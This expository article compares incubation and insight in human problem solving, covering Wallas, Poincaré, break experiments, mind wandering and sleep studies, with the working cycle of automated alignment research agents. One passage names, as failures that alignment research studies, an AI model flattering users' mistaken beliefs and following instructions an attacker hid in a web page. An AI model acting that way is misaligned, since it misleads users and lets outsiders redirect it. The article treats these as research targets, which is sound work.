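# Can automated alignment research reproduce the incubation and insight phases of human discovery?

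## The stages of discovery and the work being automated

In the psychology of problem solving, incubation is a period in which a person sets an unsolved problem aside before trying it again. Insight is solving a problem by coming to represent it differently. The idea of incubation came from scientists' and artists' accounts of their own work, and psychologists later tested it in the laboratory. The study of insight grew out of the Gestalt school, an early twentieth-century movement in psychology that introduced the concept of restructuring a problem. In 2026, AI agents began to carry out AI alignment research with little human direction, proposing methods, testing them and building on the results. Whether these agents do anything comparable depends on what incubation and insight mean in people and on what the agents do from hour to hour.

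### Wallas's four stages and Poincaré's example

The usual names for the stages of discovery come from *The Art of Thought* (1926) by Graham Wallas, an English social psychologist who divided creative work into four stages. During preparation, the thinker deliberately investigates the problem from every side. During incubation, the thinker stops consciously working on it and either rests or turns to other problems. Wallas often preferred turning to other problems because it saves time. During illumination, the idea arrives in a "flash" or "click". During verification, the thinker works deliberately again to test the idea and give it an exact form.

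Wallas allowed his stages to overlap. In passages reprinted in The Marginalian's *The Art of Thought* (2013), he describes people incubating one problem while preparing a second and verifying a third, and even incubating one aspect of a problem while consciously working on another. A century later, his stages are still presented as a foundational model of creativity, according to *Remembering the Stages, Forgetting the Person* (2026).

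Wallas drew on the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had described how he came to write his first memoir on functions he called Fuchsian, which keep their values under a certain family of transformations. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, Poincaré says he spent fifteen days trying to prove that no such functions could exist, working for an hour or two each day and getting nowhere. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas colliding until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that one class of the functions did exist.

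He then left his home in Caen for a geological excursion, which put mathematics out of his mind. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define his functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain, carried on with a conversation, and checked the result only after he got home. Another insight came to him on a seaside walk, after he had given up in disgust on some questions in arithmetic.

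The omnibus episode fits Wallas's scheme well. Poincaré prepared for weeks, went on a trip, had the idea suddenly, and checked it later at leisure. The coffee night fits less well, because he had not set the problem aside. He still took sudden illumination as a sign of long unconscious work. He considered a simpler explanation, that rest refreshes the mind, but thought it less probable. Psychologists have since proposed others, such as that a break helps people forget a wrong approach.

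Recollections of this kind are weak evidence for any of these explanations. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, points out that Poincaré was describing events from nearly thirty years earlier, although he was still an active mathematician and could have used more recent ones. Some of the most repeated stories are false, including those of Coleridge composing *Kubla Khan* in a dream and Kekulé dreaming the structure of benzene.

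Better memories would not remove the difficulty, because people tell stories about the trips on which an idea arrived and rarely about the trips on which none did. Nobody knows what Poincaré would have found had he stayed at his desk in Caen for the same number of days. People can also report that an idea came without warning, but they can't observe what produced it. To learn whether a break helps, an experimenter has to compare people who take one with people who work for the same total time without one. The gain over continuous work is called the incubation effect.

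### Impasse, restructuring and insight in one puzzle

A puzzle from the psychology paper *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* illustrates the other terms. Three switches stand outside a closed house, and one of them controls a light bulb inside, which is off at the start. The solver must work out which switch controls the bulb, and may flip the switches freely until the door opens but not after that.

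Most people start by treating the bulb as either lit or dark. One look inside can then separate only two cases, so no setting of the three switches is sure to identify the right one. A solver who has tried the obvious settings and has no idea what to do next has reached an impasse. The cause here is fixation, which means being stuck on an unhelpful approach because of recent exposure to it, recent use of it, or a strong association. *The irreconcilability of insight*, a review, describes two common forms. Mental set is the habit of reaching for methods that worked on similar-looking problems, and functional fixedness is the tendency to overlook an object's other properties because of its normal use. In this puzzle, the solver thinks of the bulb as a source of light and overlooks that it also gets hot.

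A solver who thinks of heat can turn on the first switch, wait several minutes, turn it off, turn on the second and go in. A lit bulb belongs to the second switch, a dark warm one to the first and a dark cold one to the third. The switches and rules are the same, but the observation now has three possible outcomes. Waiting and touching the bulb would have been pointless under the old description of the problem. Changing how a problem is represented so that new steps become available is called restructuring, or representational change. Analytical problems don't need this change. *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?* compares solving them to finding a way through a labyrinth, backing out of each dead end.

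Insight is the solution reached by restructuring, and the aha experience is the feeling of suddenness and certainty that often comes with it. The two do not always occur together. Someone who remembers the bulb puzzle from school can give the right answer without insight, and Poincaré admitted that his feeling of certainty sometimes deceived him, particularly about ideas that came to him half asleep in bed. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* notes that researchers have variously defined insight by the mental process, the type of task and the feeling, which is one reason findings about "insight" do not always concern the same thing. Experiments usually measure the feeling by asking people about it after they have solved a problem, as *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* describes. Researchers also disagree about whether insight requires an impasse. Hans Stuyck and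 co-authors, whose work the review on irreconcilability discusses, found that people fully experience being stuck before insight less often than earlier writers had supposed.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

The idea that solves the bulb puzzle is new to the solver, but other people have had it before. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) calls such an idea psychologically creative and reserves "historically creative" for an idea that nobody has had before. She also distinguishes three ways new ideas arise.

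Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity moves around inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, an accepted style of thinking with its own mostly unstated rules, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules. The explorer finds things that the rules allowed all along and that no one had yet visited. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules, so that ideas become possible which previously were not. Boden's example is Kekulé's benzene: as long as chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, a ring was ruled out. (The dream may be a legend, but the change to the rule was real.)

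Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, since any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. She prefers to count superficial tweaks as exploration, so someone has to judge in each case whether a change was superficial or fundamental. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI system has had a "really new" idea is about that judgement.

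Transformation gets the most admiration, but combination and exploration also matter. Boden observes that even historically creative scientists mostly do exploration, and that Shakespeare's imagery rests on combination. Poincaré thought that the most fertile combinations often join elements from distant fields, and his idea on the omnibus step linked his own functions to an existing geometry. For him, the hard part was selection, since anyone can make new combinations but nearly all are worthless, and the worthless ones hardly occur to an inventor. Boden wrote in 2009 that selection was also the difficulty for computers, because programs could combine stored concepts endlessly but lacked the broad knowledge of the world needed to pick out the interesting results. Missing knowledge is a much less convincing obstacle now that language models are trained on a large share of the world's text.

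Recombination is a narrower term than Boden's combination. It means an idea whose parts are all known and are joined in a known way, for example applying a standard training technique to one more type of data. Such an idea can be very valuable if it works, but a high score measures its value, not its novelty.

### What an automated alignment researcher does

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, and to find out whether they do. The failures it deals with include deferring to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), making claims that a source document does not support, and following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments on such problems with little human direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built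 theirs on Claude, Anthropic's language model.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any text. Its context is the text available to it while it works. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop. Each turn of that loop adds commands, results and error messages to the context, which has a limited size. Models recall the contents less accurately as the context fills up. A session is a stretch of work in one context, and a new session starts without the earlier text. A memory file holds notes outside the context that the agent can read later. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and scoring. Its design reflects guesses about what the model cannot do alone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these guesses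 become outdated as models improve.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give the clearest account of a working cycle. Before the cycle starts, four "librarian" agents write a shared survey of earlier methods. Five AARs then work in parallel on one failure, such as sycophancy in a particular small model. In each iteration an AAR

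1. reads the survey, a briefing, and a leaderboard of everything the group has tried so far;
2. searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one;
3. writes a short paper describing the method before any result exists;
4. submits the code to a monitor, a separate AI that checks it for rule-breaking;
5. trains the small model for about half an hour on a single processor;
6. sends the trained weights to an evaluator, which returns a score, and posts the result to a forum that the other AARs read.

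Then a new session begins, and the cycle repeats for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising. The training changes the weights of the small model under study, but the AAR itself carries only text from one session to the next, mainly a memory file of what it has tried and how each attempt scored.

The cycle's survey and searching clearly correspond to Wallas's preparation stage, and its evaluator is an unusually strict form of verification. Anything like illumination has to happen in the second step, when the agent comes up with candidates and chooses among them. No step corresponds to incubation. A fresh session clears the context, but the agent immediately returns to the same problem with its notes, so this is at most a partial analogue of a break.

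### Problems with a score and problems without one

The cycle depends on step six. Wen and colleagues call a problem outcome-gradable when success on it can be measured automatically. Their own problem was to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one, and their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR). Write *w* for the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* for the accuracy of the student that the teacher trained, and *c* for the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct answers. Then

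PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

so that 0 means no improvement on the teacher and 1 means that the whole gap has closed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says openly that the team chose this problem because it suits automation unusually well, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains what makes the others difficult. It places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts can verify success on a crisp task, such as a proof, but may reasonably disagree about whether the output of a fuzzy task is any good. The worst cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. One of the paper's main examples is deciding what to measure. Researchers cannot give a powerful AI system real opportunities to do serious harm and count how often it takes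 them, so they have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or deliberately flawed small models. They must then judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about, which no scoring program can do for them. PGR itself answers a conceptual question of this sort, because someone first had to see that a weak model teaching a strong one could stand in for humans supervising machines more capable than themselves.

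Scored problems, like conceptual ones, can require insight as well as search. For example, solving the bulb puzzle takes restructuring, even though anyone can check the answer in a minute. An AAR could in principle restructure a problem whose score someone else fixed in advance. But a fixed score means the agent doesn't choose what counts as success, and making that choice is a good part of the difficulty in alignment.

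### Two meanings of "reproduce"

For automated research, reproducing incubation and insight could mean getting the same kind of result as people do, or getting it by the same kind of process. The result would be useful ideas of the sort that people reach after a break or a change of view. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* draws a similar distinction between producing creativity in machines and using computers to understand it in people. Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish weak from strong equivalence between a program and a mind, as *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, illustrates the difference with an artificial heart, which does the job of a natural heart but is built from entirely different materials.

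Evidence about results is comparatively easy to describe. The agent's idea should work on data and models that weren't used to find it, and it should be more than a recombination of earlier work. Any comparison with people should give both sides similar time and similar chances to revise, because otherwise the gap between them will partly reflect unequal conditions.

Evidence about a system's process has to come from how it succeeds and fails. The textbook chapter lists several types of evidence that psychologists use, including relative complexity, errors and intermediate states. If a system works the way people do, problems that are harder for people should also be harder for the system, and a misleading hint that traps people should trap it too. Its intermediate states should show a stuck period and then a changed representation before the answer appears. For incubation, the decisive test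 is still comparing a break with continuous work of equal length, ideally with a further check on what the break changed. Researchers have an advantage with AI agents because they can clear a context, edit a memory file or examine a model's internal activity directly, which they can't do with people. An "aha" in a model's working notes is only a self-report, and self-reports were already the weak point of the human evidence.

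Reaching the same result as a human researcher doesn't show that an automated system used the same process. Anthropic suggests that agents running very many cheap experiments might "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with better taste would have reached directly. That looks very different from human discovery, but how different it is depends on what happens in people. Poincaré guessed that the unconscious mind blindly forms great numbers of combinations, and that a sense of mathematical beauty lets only a few through to awareness. If he was right, human incubation also produces many candidates and then filters them, and the comparison depends on how good the filter is.

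## Word puzzles and the effect of a break

To measure the incubation effect, psychologists replace Poincaré's geological excursion with a few minutes of an unrelated filler task. In the usual design, which Gilhooly calls delayed incubation, one group works on a problem for a set time, does the filler task, and then returns to the problem for another set time. A control group works for the same total working time without a break. If the break group works for five minutes, does a filler task for ten and works for five more, the control group works for ten minutes straight.

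The groups spend equal time working, but the break group also has a ten-minute break, during which people may keep thinking about the problem whatever the experimenter told them. The break also gives them a rest from the problem.

Most of this research uses either insight puzzles, like the one with the light bulb, which have one correct answer, or divergent tasks, which have many. In the most common divergent task, people list unusual uses for a brick or some other household object, and the experimenter counts the ideas and scores their originality.

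### One puzzle with and without misleading cues

In a remote-associates item, the solver sees three words, such as *cottage*, *Swiss* and *cake*, and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them. Most people begin with strong associations, like banks, watches and chocolate for *Swiss*, and birthdays and chocolate for *cake*. *Chocolate* fits those two words but not *cottage*. The answer is *cheese*, as in cottage cheese, Swiss cheese and cheesecake. Solvers know all three phrases, but they fail because a stronger association keeps coming to mind before the weaker one they need.

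An experimenter can cause this kind of fixation on purpose. For example, she can print *holiday* beside *cottage*, *chocolate* beside *Swiss* and *birthday* beside *cake*. The added words make the wrong phrases easier to recall and *cheese* harder to think of. A comparison group sees only *cottage*, *Swiss* and *cake*. Because the experimenter chose the misleading words, she knows what the solvers are likely to be stuck on, which nobody knows in a natural impasse, and she can check later whether they still remember those words.

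Smith and Blankenship (1989), in *Incubation effects*, used this method in four experiments with rebuses, puzzles that hide a phrase in the layout of words ("you just me" stands for "just between you and me"). People given misleading clues solved fewer puzzles at first. After a break, people solved more of the puzzles they had failed, and the groups with the most incubation had also forgotten the most misleading clues. In 1991 Smith and Blankenship tested people on remote associates, with or without misleading words. The misleading words caused fixation, and a delay before the second attempt helped people recover from it. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler later found that a break helped with such puzzles only when people had first been misdirected (*Incubation Benefits Only After People Have Been Misdirected*, 2007).

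People forget the clues and solve the puzzles after the same delay, but this does not prove that the forgetting causes the solving. Other experimenters therefore weakened the memories directly. Koppel and Storm told people to forget the misleading words, and Angello and colleagues had people suppress them repeatedly. Both procedures improved performance on verbal insight problems, which is good evidence that forgetting a wrong idea can help people find a solution. These experiments do not show how often people are stuck because of a wrong idea when no experimenter has planted one.

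### How much a break helps

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found a positive effect, with an average *d* of 0.29. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, analysed 195 effect sizes from 52 studies and obtained 0.393, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.253 to 0.533. The measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores in units of the spread within the groups:

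*d* = (average with a break − average without) / standard deviation.

If people who work without a break solve 8 out of 20 puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 4, then a *d* of 0.393 means that people who take a break solve about 9.6. If you pick one person at random from each group, the one who took the break will have the higher score about 61 times in 100, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. With no effect it would be 50, and with Sio and Ormerod's *d* of 0.29 it is 58. So a break is worth taking if it has no downside, but it would be hard to tell from one person's score whether they had taken one.

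Sio and Ormerod also found that a break helps more on divergent tasks than on verbal or visual insight puzzles. For divergent tasks alone, the average *d* was about 0.65, which means that a person who took a break would outscore one who didn't about 68 times in 100. This matters for comparisons with scientific discovery because a break helps more with producing many ideas than with finding the one that works.

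Sio and Ormerod also found that a break helped more when people had worked longer before it, as Wallas would have expected. Perhaps people have to get properly stuck before a break can help. Working longer also gives them more time to settle on a wrong approach, so the finding fits several explanations equally well.

The two meta-analyses differ on whether the difficulty of the filler task matters. In the 2009 analysis, demanding fillers reduced the benefit, and for verbal insight puzzles an easy filler worked better than plain rest. Liu and colleagues found no such effect. These comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments, since studies with easy fillers may differ from studies with hard ones in many other ways. Liu and colleagues did find that the type of cue mattered, and they take this as a sign that breaks loosen rigid thinking. But they describe the average effect for misleading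 cues as "more negative", so the direction of the result is unclear.

Both averages may be too high. Journals publish experiments that find an effect more readily than experiments that find nothing, so an average of published results tends to overstate the effect. Liu and colleagues' confidence interval does not account for unpublished experiments. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024), in *The impact of creativity training on creative performance*, criticise earlier meta-analyses in a neighbouring field for overlooking this problem and the influence of study quality. Small samples make the overstatement worse. An experiment needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.39, and when a much smaller one does find a significant effect, its estimate is usually inflated.

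### Four explanations

Assuming the effect is real but modest, there are four main explanations of what a break does, and more than one may be right.

*Unconscious work* is closest to Poincaré's view. People stop thinking about the problem, but associations keep spreading through memory without their noticing. Gilhooly suggests a more general way of selecting good ideas than Poincaré's sense of mathematical beauty. The goal of solving the problem stays active in memory, too weakly for awareness, and passes activation to related ideas. When one of those ideas fits the goal, the two strengthen each other until both become conscious.

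*Forgetting the wrong approach* means that the unhelpful idea fades during the break and the solver then makes a fresh start, with no hidden thinking needed. The psychologist Eliaz Segal proposed a simpler version, in which the solver only has to move attention away from the problem.

On the *intermittent conscious work* account, the incubation effect arises only because the break group spends longer on the problem. People keep returning to it in their thoughts when they are supposed to be doing the filler task.

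*Chance cues* come from outside the solver's mind. In their prepared-mind hypothesis, Colleen Seifert and her colleagues proposed that a failed attempt leaves a lasting trace of the unsolved problem in memory, so the solver recognises something relevant when it turns up later. They asked people general-knowledge questions, then included some of the answers in a seemingly unrelated word-recognition task. Seeing an answer there helped people on questions they had earlier failed.

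The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | A break before any work on the problem | Most helpful filler task | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious work | Helps | One unlike the problem, which leaves the needed mental resources free | People improve even when no wrong approach blocked them |
| Forgetting the wrong approach | Little or no help, because no wrong approach has formed | One like the problem, which interferes with memory of the wrong approach | People who forget the misleading idea solve more |
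| Intermittent conscious work | Helps | An easy one, which leaves room to think | Performance on the filler task suffers |
| Chance cues | Little help, because the solver has not yet failed | One that happens to contain relevant cues | Problems improve only if a cue for them turned up |

### Testing them with immediate breaks

The first column of predictions is the basis of what Gilhooly calls immediate incubation, in which people read the instructions, do the filler task before starting on the problem, and then work without interruption. In a 2012 experiment, Gilhooly and colleagues compared immediate breaks, delayed breaks and no break on the task of listing unusual uses. Both kinds of break improved the number and novelty of the ideas, and the immediate break helped more. This seems to count against forgetting as the explanation, since people who have not started have nothing to forget.

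The same experiment tested for intermittent conscious work, in which people secretly work on the main problem during the filler task. The fillers were anagrams and mental rotation (judging how shapes look when turned). If people had done this, they should have scored lower on the fillers than people who did only those tasks. They scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. People who neglected the filler should also have scored higher on the main task, but six of the eight correlations were in the opposite direction.

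Gilhooly concludes that it's safe to rule this explanation out. That is a little strong, because a few passing thoughts might not slow anyone down enough to measure. But such thoughts do not seem to help much. In *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, Murray, Liang and colleagues interrupted people during a filler task to ask what they were thinking about. With an easy filler, 50 of 95 people reported at least one thought about the creativity task ahead, but they scored no better on it than the other 45.

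In 2013, Gilhooly's group tested whether the type of filler task matters, using one verbal and one spatial problem and again placing the break before any work. Spatial fillers helped more with the verbal problem, and verbal fillers helped more with the spatial one. That fits unconscious work, which should suffer when the filler competes for the same mental resources. If forgetting were responsible, a similar filler should have helped more, because it interferes more with the wrong approach. When the break comes after some work, people might also benefit from a different activity because it rests the kind of thinking they had been using, but here they had not yet started work on the problem.

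The best reply from the forgetting side is that people can fixate on a wrong approach even before an immediate break, without having worked on the problem. A person who reads "unusual uses for a brick" immediately thinks of building a wall, and ten minutes of mental rotation may let that thought fade. The two sides have also relied on different tasks. Most of the evidence for immediate breaks comes from listing uses, where a dull first idea does little harm because the next one can be better. The evidence for forgetting comes mainly from puzzles with one answer, where a persistent wrong idea can block a solver completely. Gilhooly accepts that both processes could operate in a delayed break, with forgetting removing obstacles to unconscious work.

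*The Experience of Insight Follows Incubation in the Compound Remote Associates Task* describes an experiment that varied how fixated people were on remote-associates items. Initial fixation did not predict how much they improved after the break, which is a real difficulty for the forgetting explanation. People were also more likely to report an experience of insight on items they solved after incubation. The experimenters interpret this as a shift towards unconscious thinking, though such self-reports are weak evidence for that.

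Experiments on the length of the break have also produced conflicting results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *The incubation effect of creative thinking* that longer breaks should help more if people need time to forget, and length should make no difference if a shift of attention is enough. In a 1995 study that Gilhooly describes, Smith found that longer breaks led to more forgetting of misleading cues, and people who had forgotten them were more likely to solve the problem. Segal had people work on a geometry puzzle until they felt stuck and then gave them 4 or 12 minutes with a crossword or a newspaper. The breaks helped, but neither their length nor the activity made any difference.

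Experimenters argue for unconscious work largely by elimination, ruling out conscious thought and forgetting as well as they can. More direct evidence would show the answer becoming active in memory before the person has it. Gilhooly cites an experiment that comes close. When people failed to solve remote-associates items, the solution word was more active in their memory after an immediate break than without one. Gilhooly's broader support is less secure. It includes a meta-analysis of 92 studies of decision-making, in which people chose better after a distraction, with an effect size of 0.224. In 2015 Nieuwenstein and colleagues tried to reproduce this result in a much larger experiment and found no advantage. In their own meta-analysis, they traced the earlier successes to studies with small samples.

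The simplest explanation of how a chance cue helps is that it passively sends activation through memory to the solution. Smith, Sifonis and Tindell rejected this explanation after three experiments, reported in *Hints Do Not Evoke Solutions Via Passive Spreading Activation*. Seifert and colleagues' idea is still viable, because in their account the solver connects the cue to a stored failure. But chance cues cannot fully explain the laboratory effect, since few people will happen to come across *cheese* while judging rotated shapes.

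### Does letting the mind wander help?

An easy filler task leaves people free to daydream, and many popular accounts of creativity credit daydreaming for ideas people have in the shower. *Inspired by Distraction* (Baird, Smallwood and colleagues, 2012) provides the main experimental support. In the study, 145 students listed unusual uses for two objects, with two minutes for each. Some then went straight on to a second round, while the others first spent 12 minutes sitting quietly, doing an easy task, or doing a harder one. In the easy task, digits appeared one by one, and students judged whether each coloured digit was odd or even. In the harder task, they made that judgement about the digit just before a coloured question mark, so they had to keep each digit in mind.

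The second round repeated the two old objects and added two new ones. The students who had done the easy task improved significantly more on the old objects than each of the other three groups, as measured by the number of ideas that no one else in the sample had. The groups did not differ on the new objects. Baird and colleagues could therefore say that the break had helped with problems the students had already met, rather than making them more creative in general. The easy-task group also reported more mind wandering than the hard-task group, but no more deliberate thinking about the creativity task.

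The evidence that mind wandering led to better ideas was weaker than the paper's reputation suggests. After the break, students rated from memory how much their minds had wandered, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.47 for the easy task and 2.15 for the hard one, a barely significant difference. With about 36 people in each condition, the experiment would detect an incubation effect of average size less than half the time. The groups had also done different tasks, so any other difference between the tasks could have caused the improvement.

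Later attempts to reproduce the result mostly failed. In several experiments, Smeekens and Kane (2016) found no relation between mind wandering during the break and creativity afterwards, and neither did Steindorf and co-workers. Murray and colleagues then ran two preregistered studies, with plans fixed in advance and a total of 443 people after exclusions. The second study followed the original more closely. People listed uses for a marble or a balloon, did an easy or a hard digit task for 12 minutes, and tried again. The hard task required people to remember digits from two steps back, so the groups differed in mind wandering much more than they had in the original. When interrupted at intervals, people in the easy group were thinking about something other than the digits 44% of the time, compared with 13% in the hard group.

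If mind wandering produces ideas, a difference that large should have shown up in the second round. The average creativity rating for the repeated object was 2.48 after the easy task and 2.51 after the hard one. Murray and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about seven times more likely if mind wandering had no effect on the repeated problem than if it had one.

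This is strong evidence against the mind-wandering explanation for this kind of task. It provides little evidence about whether breaks help, because Murray and colleagues had no group that worked straight through. Teng and Lien (2022), in *Propensity or diversity?*, included such a group and found no benefit from a break with an easy task that encourages mind wandering, while a focused-breathing exercise worked better. They suggest that the variety of people's wandering thoughts matters more than the amount, since a person can spend a whole break on the same worry.

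Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, separated mind wandering that people noticed from mind wandering they did not notice. Neither kind affected how well people listed uses for objects. On remote associates problems, noticed mind wandering was associated with better performance on easy repeated items, and unnoticed mind wandering with worse performance on new items of moderate difficulty. The study had only 85 participants and many combinations of problem type, difficulty and awareness, so one or two such results could easily arise by chance. People listed more uses after the break, especially for objects they had already seen, but everyone took a break, so a second try at the same object might have produced that gain by itself.

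The original finding is still influential. Murray and colleagues counted 537 citations of it since 2017, compared with 93 for Smeekens and Kane's failures to reproduce it. Murray and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using the finding to support theories of mind wandering. Their evidence justifies this when mind wandering is measured as any thought unrelated to the task, which includes planning dinner and worrying about an exam. Freer, more exploratory daydreaming might still help, but nobody has shown that it does.

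### From ten-minute puzzles to research lasting months

For short laboratory puzzles, then, a break helps a little on average. It helps more with listing ideas than with finding a single answer, and it can undo fixation that an experimenter has caused. Whether unconscious work adds anything to forgetting is still in dispute. Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *Creativity*, use the word "incubation" for anything from a few moments of mind wandering to weeks away from a problem, but the experiments above concern only the short end of that range. (A night's sleep is a separate case, since it may change memories as well as pass the time.)

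Evidence from working researchers is scarcer and of a different kind. Gable et al. (2019) asked professional physicists and writers about their most creative idea of each day. About a fifth of the ideas had come while the person was doing and thinking about something else. Those ideas were no more creative than the ones people had at work, but they were more likely to overcome an impasse and to feel like an "aha" moment. This fits the view that breaks help people who are stuck. But the study had no comparison group of people who stayed at their desks, and someone who has been stuck for a week has had many more breaks in which an idea could arrive.

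Some of the ways a break helps in laboratory experiments probably get weaker over a long project. In an experiment, the wrong idea is often a word the solver read minutes earlier, and 15 minutes may be enough to forget it. A researcher's wrong idea may be a method she learned as a student and has used successfully ever since, which she won't forget during a two-week holiday. Clearing a language model's context has a similar limit, since it removes recent text but not the habits learned in training.

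Gilhooly argues that nobody can multiply 364 by 279 unconsciously, because each step needs the previous step's exact result, and holding exact results in mind takes conscious attention. Poincaré made the same observation about long calculations. So unconscious association might suggest that two areas of mathematics are connected, but it could not carry out a proof. Gilhooly also says that his account needs further work before it covers larger real-life problems.

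Chance cues and intermittent work, however, should matter much more over months than over minutes. A researcher who leaves a problem for a month will read papers, talk to colleagues, and think about the problem now and then. If she comes back with the answer, any of these could be the reason. To separate them, someone would have to randomly assign researchers to take long breaks or keep working, with equal total working time and problems of similar difficulty. Detecting an effect as small as the one in the laboratory would take about a hundred researchers in each group.

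## Sleep and the discovery of a hidden rule

A night's sleep might help more with an unsolved problem than a ten-minute filler task, because the sleeping brain keeps processing recent memories. Sleep helps to stabilise new memories, a process called consolidation. Some researchers think that it also reorganises them, so that a person wakes up with a different representation of the problem. This is difficult to test with ordinary puzzles, because people sit silently until they have the answer and the experimenter can't see how they reached it. Many sleep researchers therefore use a task in which the discovery shows up in people's behaviour.

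### The number reduction task

In the number reduction task, described in *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013), people reduce a string of eight digits, each 1, 4 or 9, to a single digit. They start by applying one of two rules to the first two digits. If the digits are the same, the answer is that digit. If they differ, the answer is the third possible digit, so 1 and 4 give 9. They then apply the same rules to this answer and the next digit, and continue to the end of the string.

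For the string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4, the steps are:

| Step | Digits compared | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 and 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 and 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 and 4 | 9 |

The final result is 9. The experimenters do not mention that the last three answers always mirror the three before them. In this example, answers two to four are 9 1 4, and answers five to seven are 4 1 9. The second answer is therefore always the final result, and anyone who notices this can stop after two steps. The digits change on every trial, so nobody can find the rule by memorising a sequence of key presses.

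When people discover the rule, their time per string drops abruptly, from about 8.7 to 2.4 seconds in one experiment, so experimenters can tell when the discovery happens without relying on reports of an aha experience. They can also detect partial knowledge, because some people start typing the last, predictable answers faster than the earlier ones before they can say why. Psychologists call this implicit learning.

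### A full night's sleep

In 2004, Ullrich Wagner and colleagues gave 66 people three blocks of 30 strings and tested them again eight hours later. Between sessions, one group slept overnight, another stayed awake overnight, and a third spent a normal day awake. Of the 22 who slept, 13 (59%) found the rule in the second session, compared with 5 of 22 (23%) in each of the waking groups.

The daytime group makes it unlikely that the others failed simply because they had missed a night's sleep. Two more groups of 20 did the task without earlier practice, one in the morning after sleeping and one in the evening, and five people in each found the rule. So sleep helped only people who had already worked on the task, which means it did more than make them sharper the next morning.

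This experiment was well controlled and found a large effect, but its groups were small. A rough 95% confidence interval for the advantage of sleep over waking runs from 12 to 60 percentage points. A later experiment with the same task, *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection*, gave much weaker support. Four of 22 people (18%) found the rule after a quiet night's sleep, and nobody did after staying awake. The difference was not statistically significant, and the sleepers did slightly worse than those who stayed awake in the 2004 experiment.

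Verleger and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the night matters. Deep slow-wave sleep comes mostly in the first half, and REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and the most vivid dreams, mostly in the second. They had 55 people do the task before and after three hours of sleep in either the first or second half of the night. Nine of 29 found the rule after early sleep and 5 of 26 after late sleep, and neither share was clearly above the usual waking rate. Across both groups, 26 people had shown implicit learning before they slept, and the early sleepers among them were more likely to become aware of the rule. Verleger and colleagues attribute this to slow-wave sleep, but the result comes from a small subgroup and only just reached significance. Just as many people found the rule without having shown implicit learning beforehand as after having shown it.

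### Two nap experiments that disagree

Thomas Edison supposedly napped holding metal balls, which would fall and wake him as he drifted off, in time to catch an idea. Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, tested a version of this method. They gave 103 people two blocks of the number reduction task, then a 20-minute break in a reclining chair with their eyes closed and a bottle in one hand. Sixteen had found the rule before the break and were left out of the comparison. Electrodes showed which of the others stayed awake, which reached only N1, the first and lightest stage of sleep, and which went on to the deeper stage N2. The N1 group spent only about a minute in that stage on average, yet 83% of them found the rule afterwards.

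*N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments* (Löwe, Petzka and colleagues, 2025) tried to repeat the finding with a different task, and preregistered the prediction that N1 would help. People watched clouds of moving dots and learned from feedback which of two keys to press. At first only the direction of movement mattered, and on the hardest trials just 5% of the dots moved together, so people were almost guessing. After 350 trials, the colour of the dots also began to predict the correct key, but people were not told this. Anyone who noticed could suddenly get even the hardest trials right. The 20-minute nap came 50 trials after the change. The analysis kept 68 of the 90 people tested, excluding those who had noticed the colour rule before the nap and those with poor recordings.

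The shares who found the hidden rule after the break were:

| Deepest state reached | Lacaux and colleagues | Löwe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| N2 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

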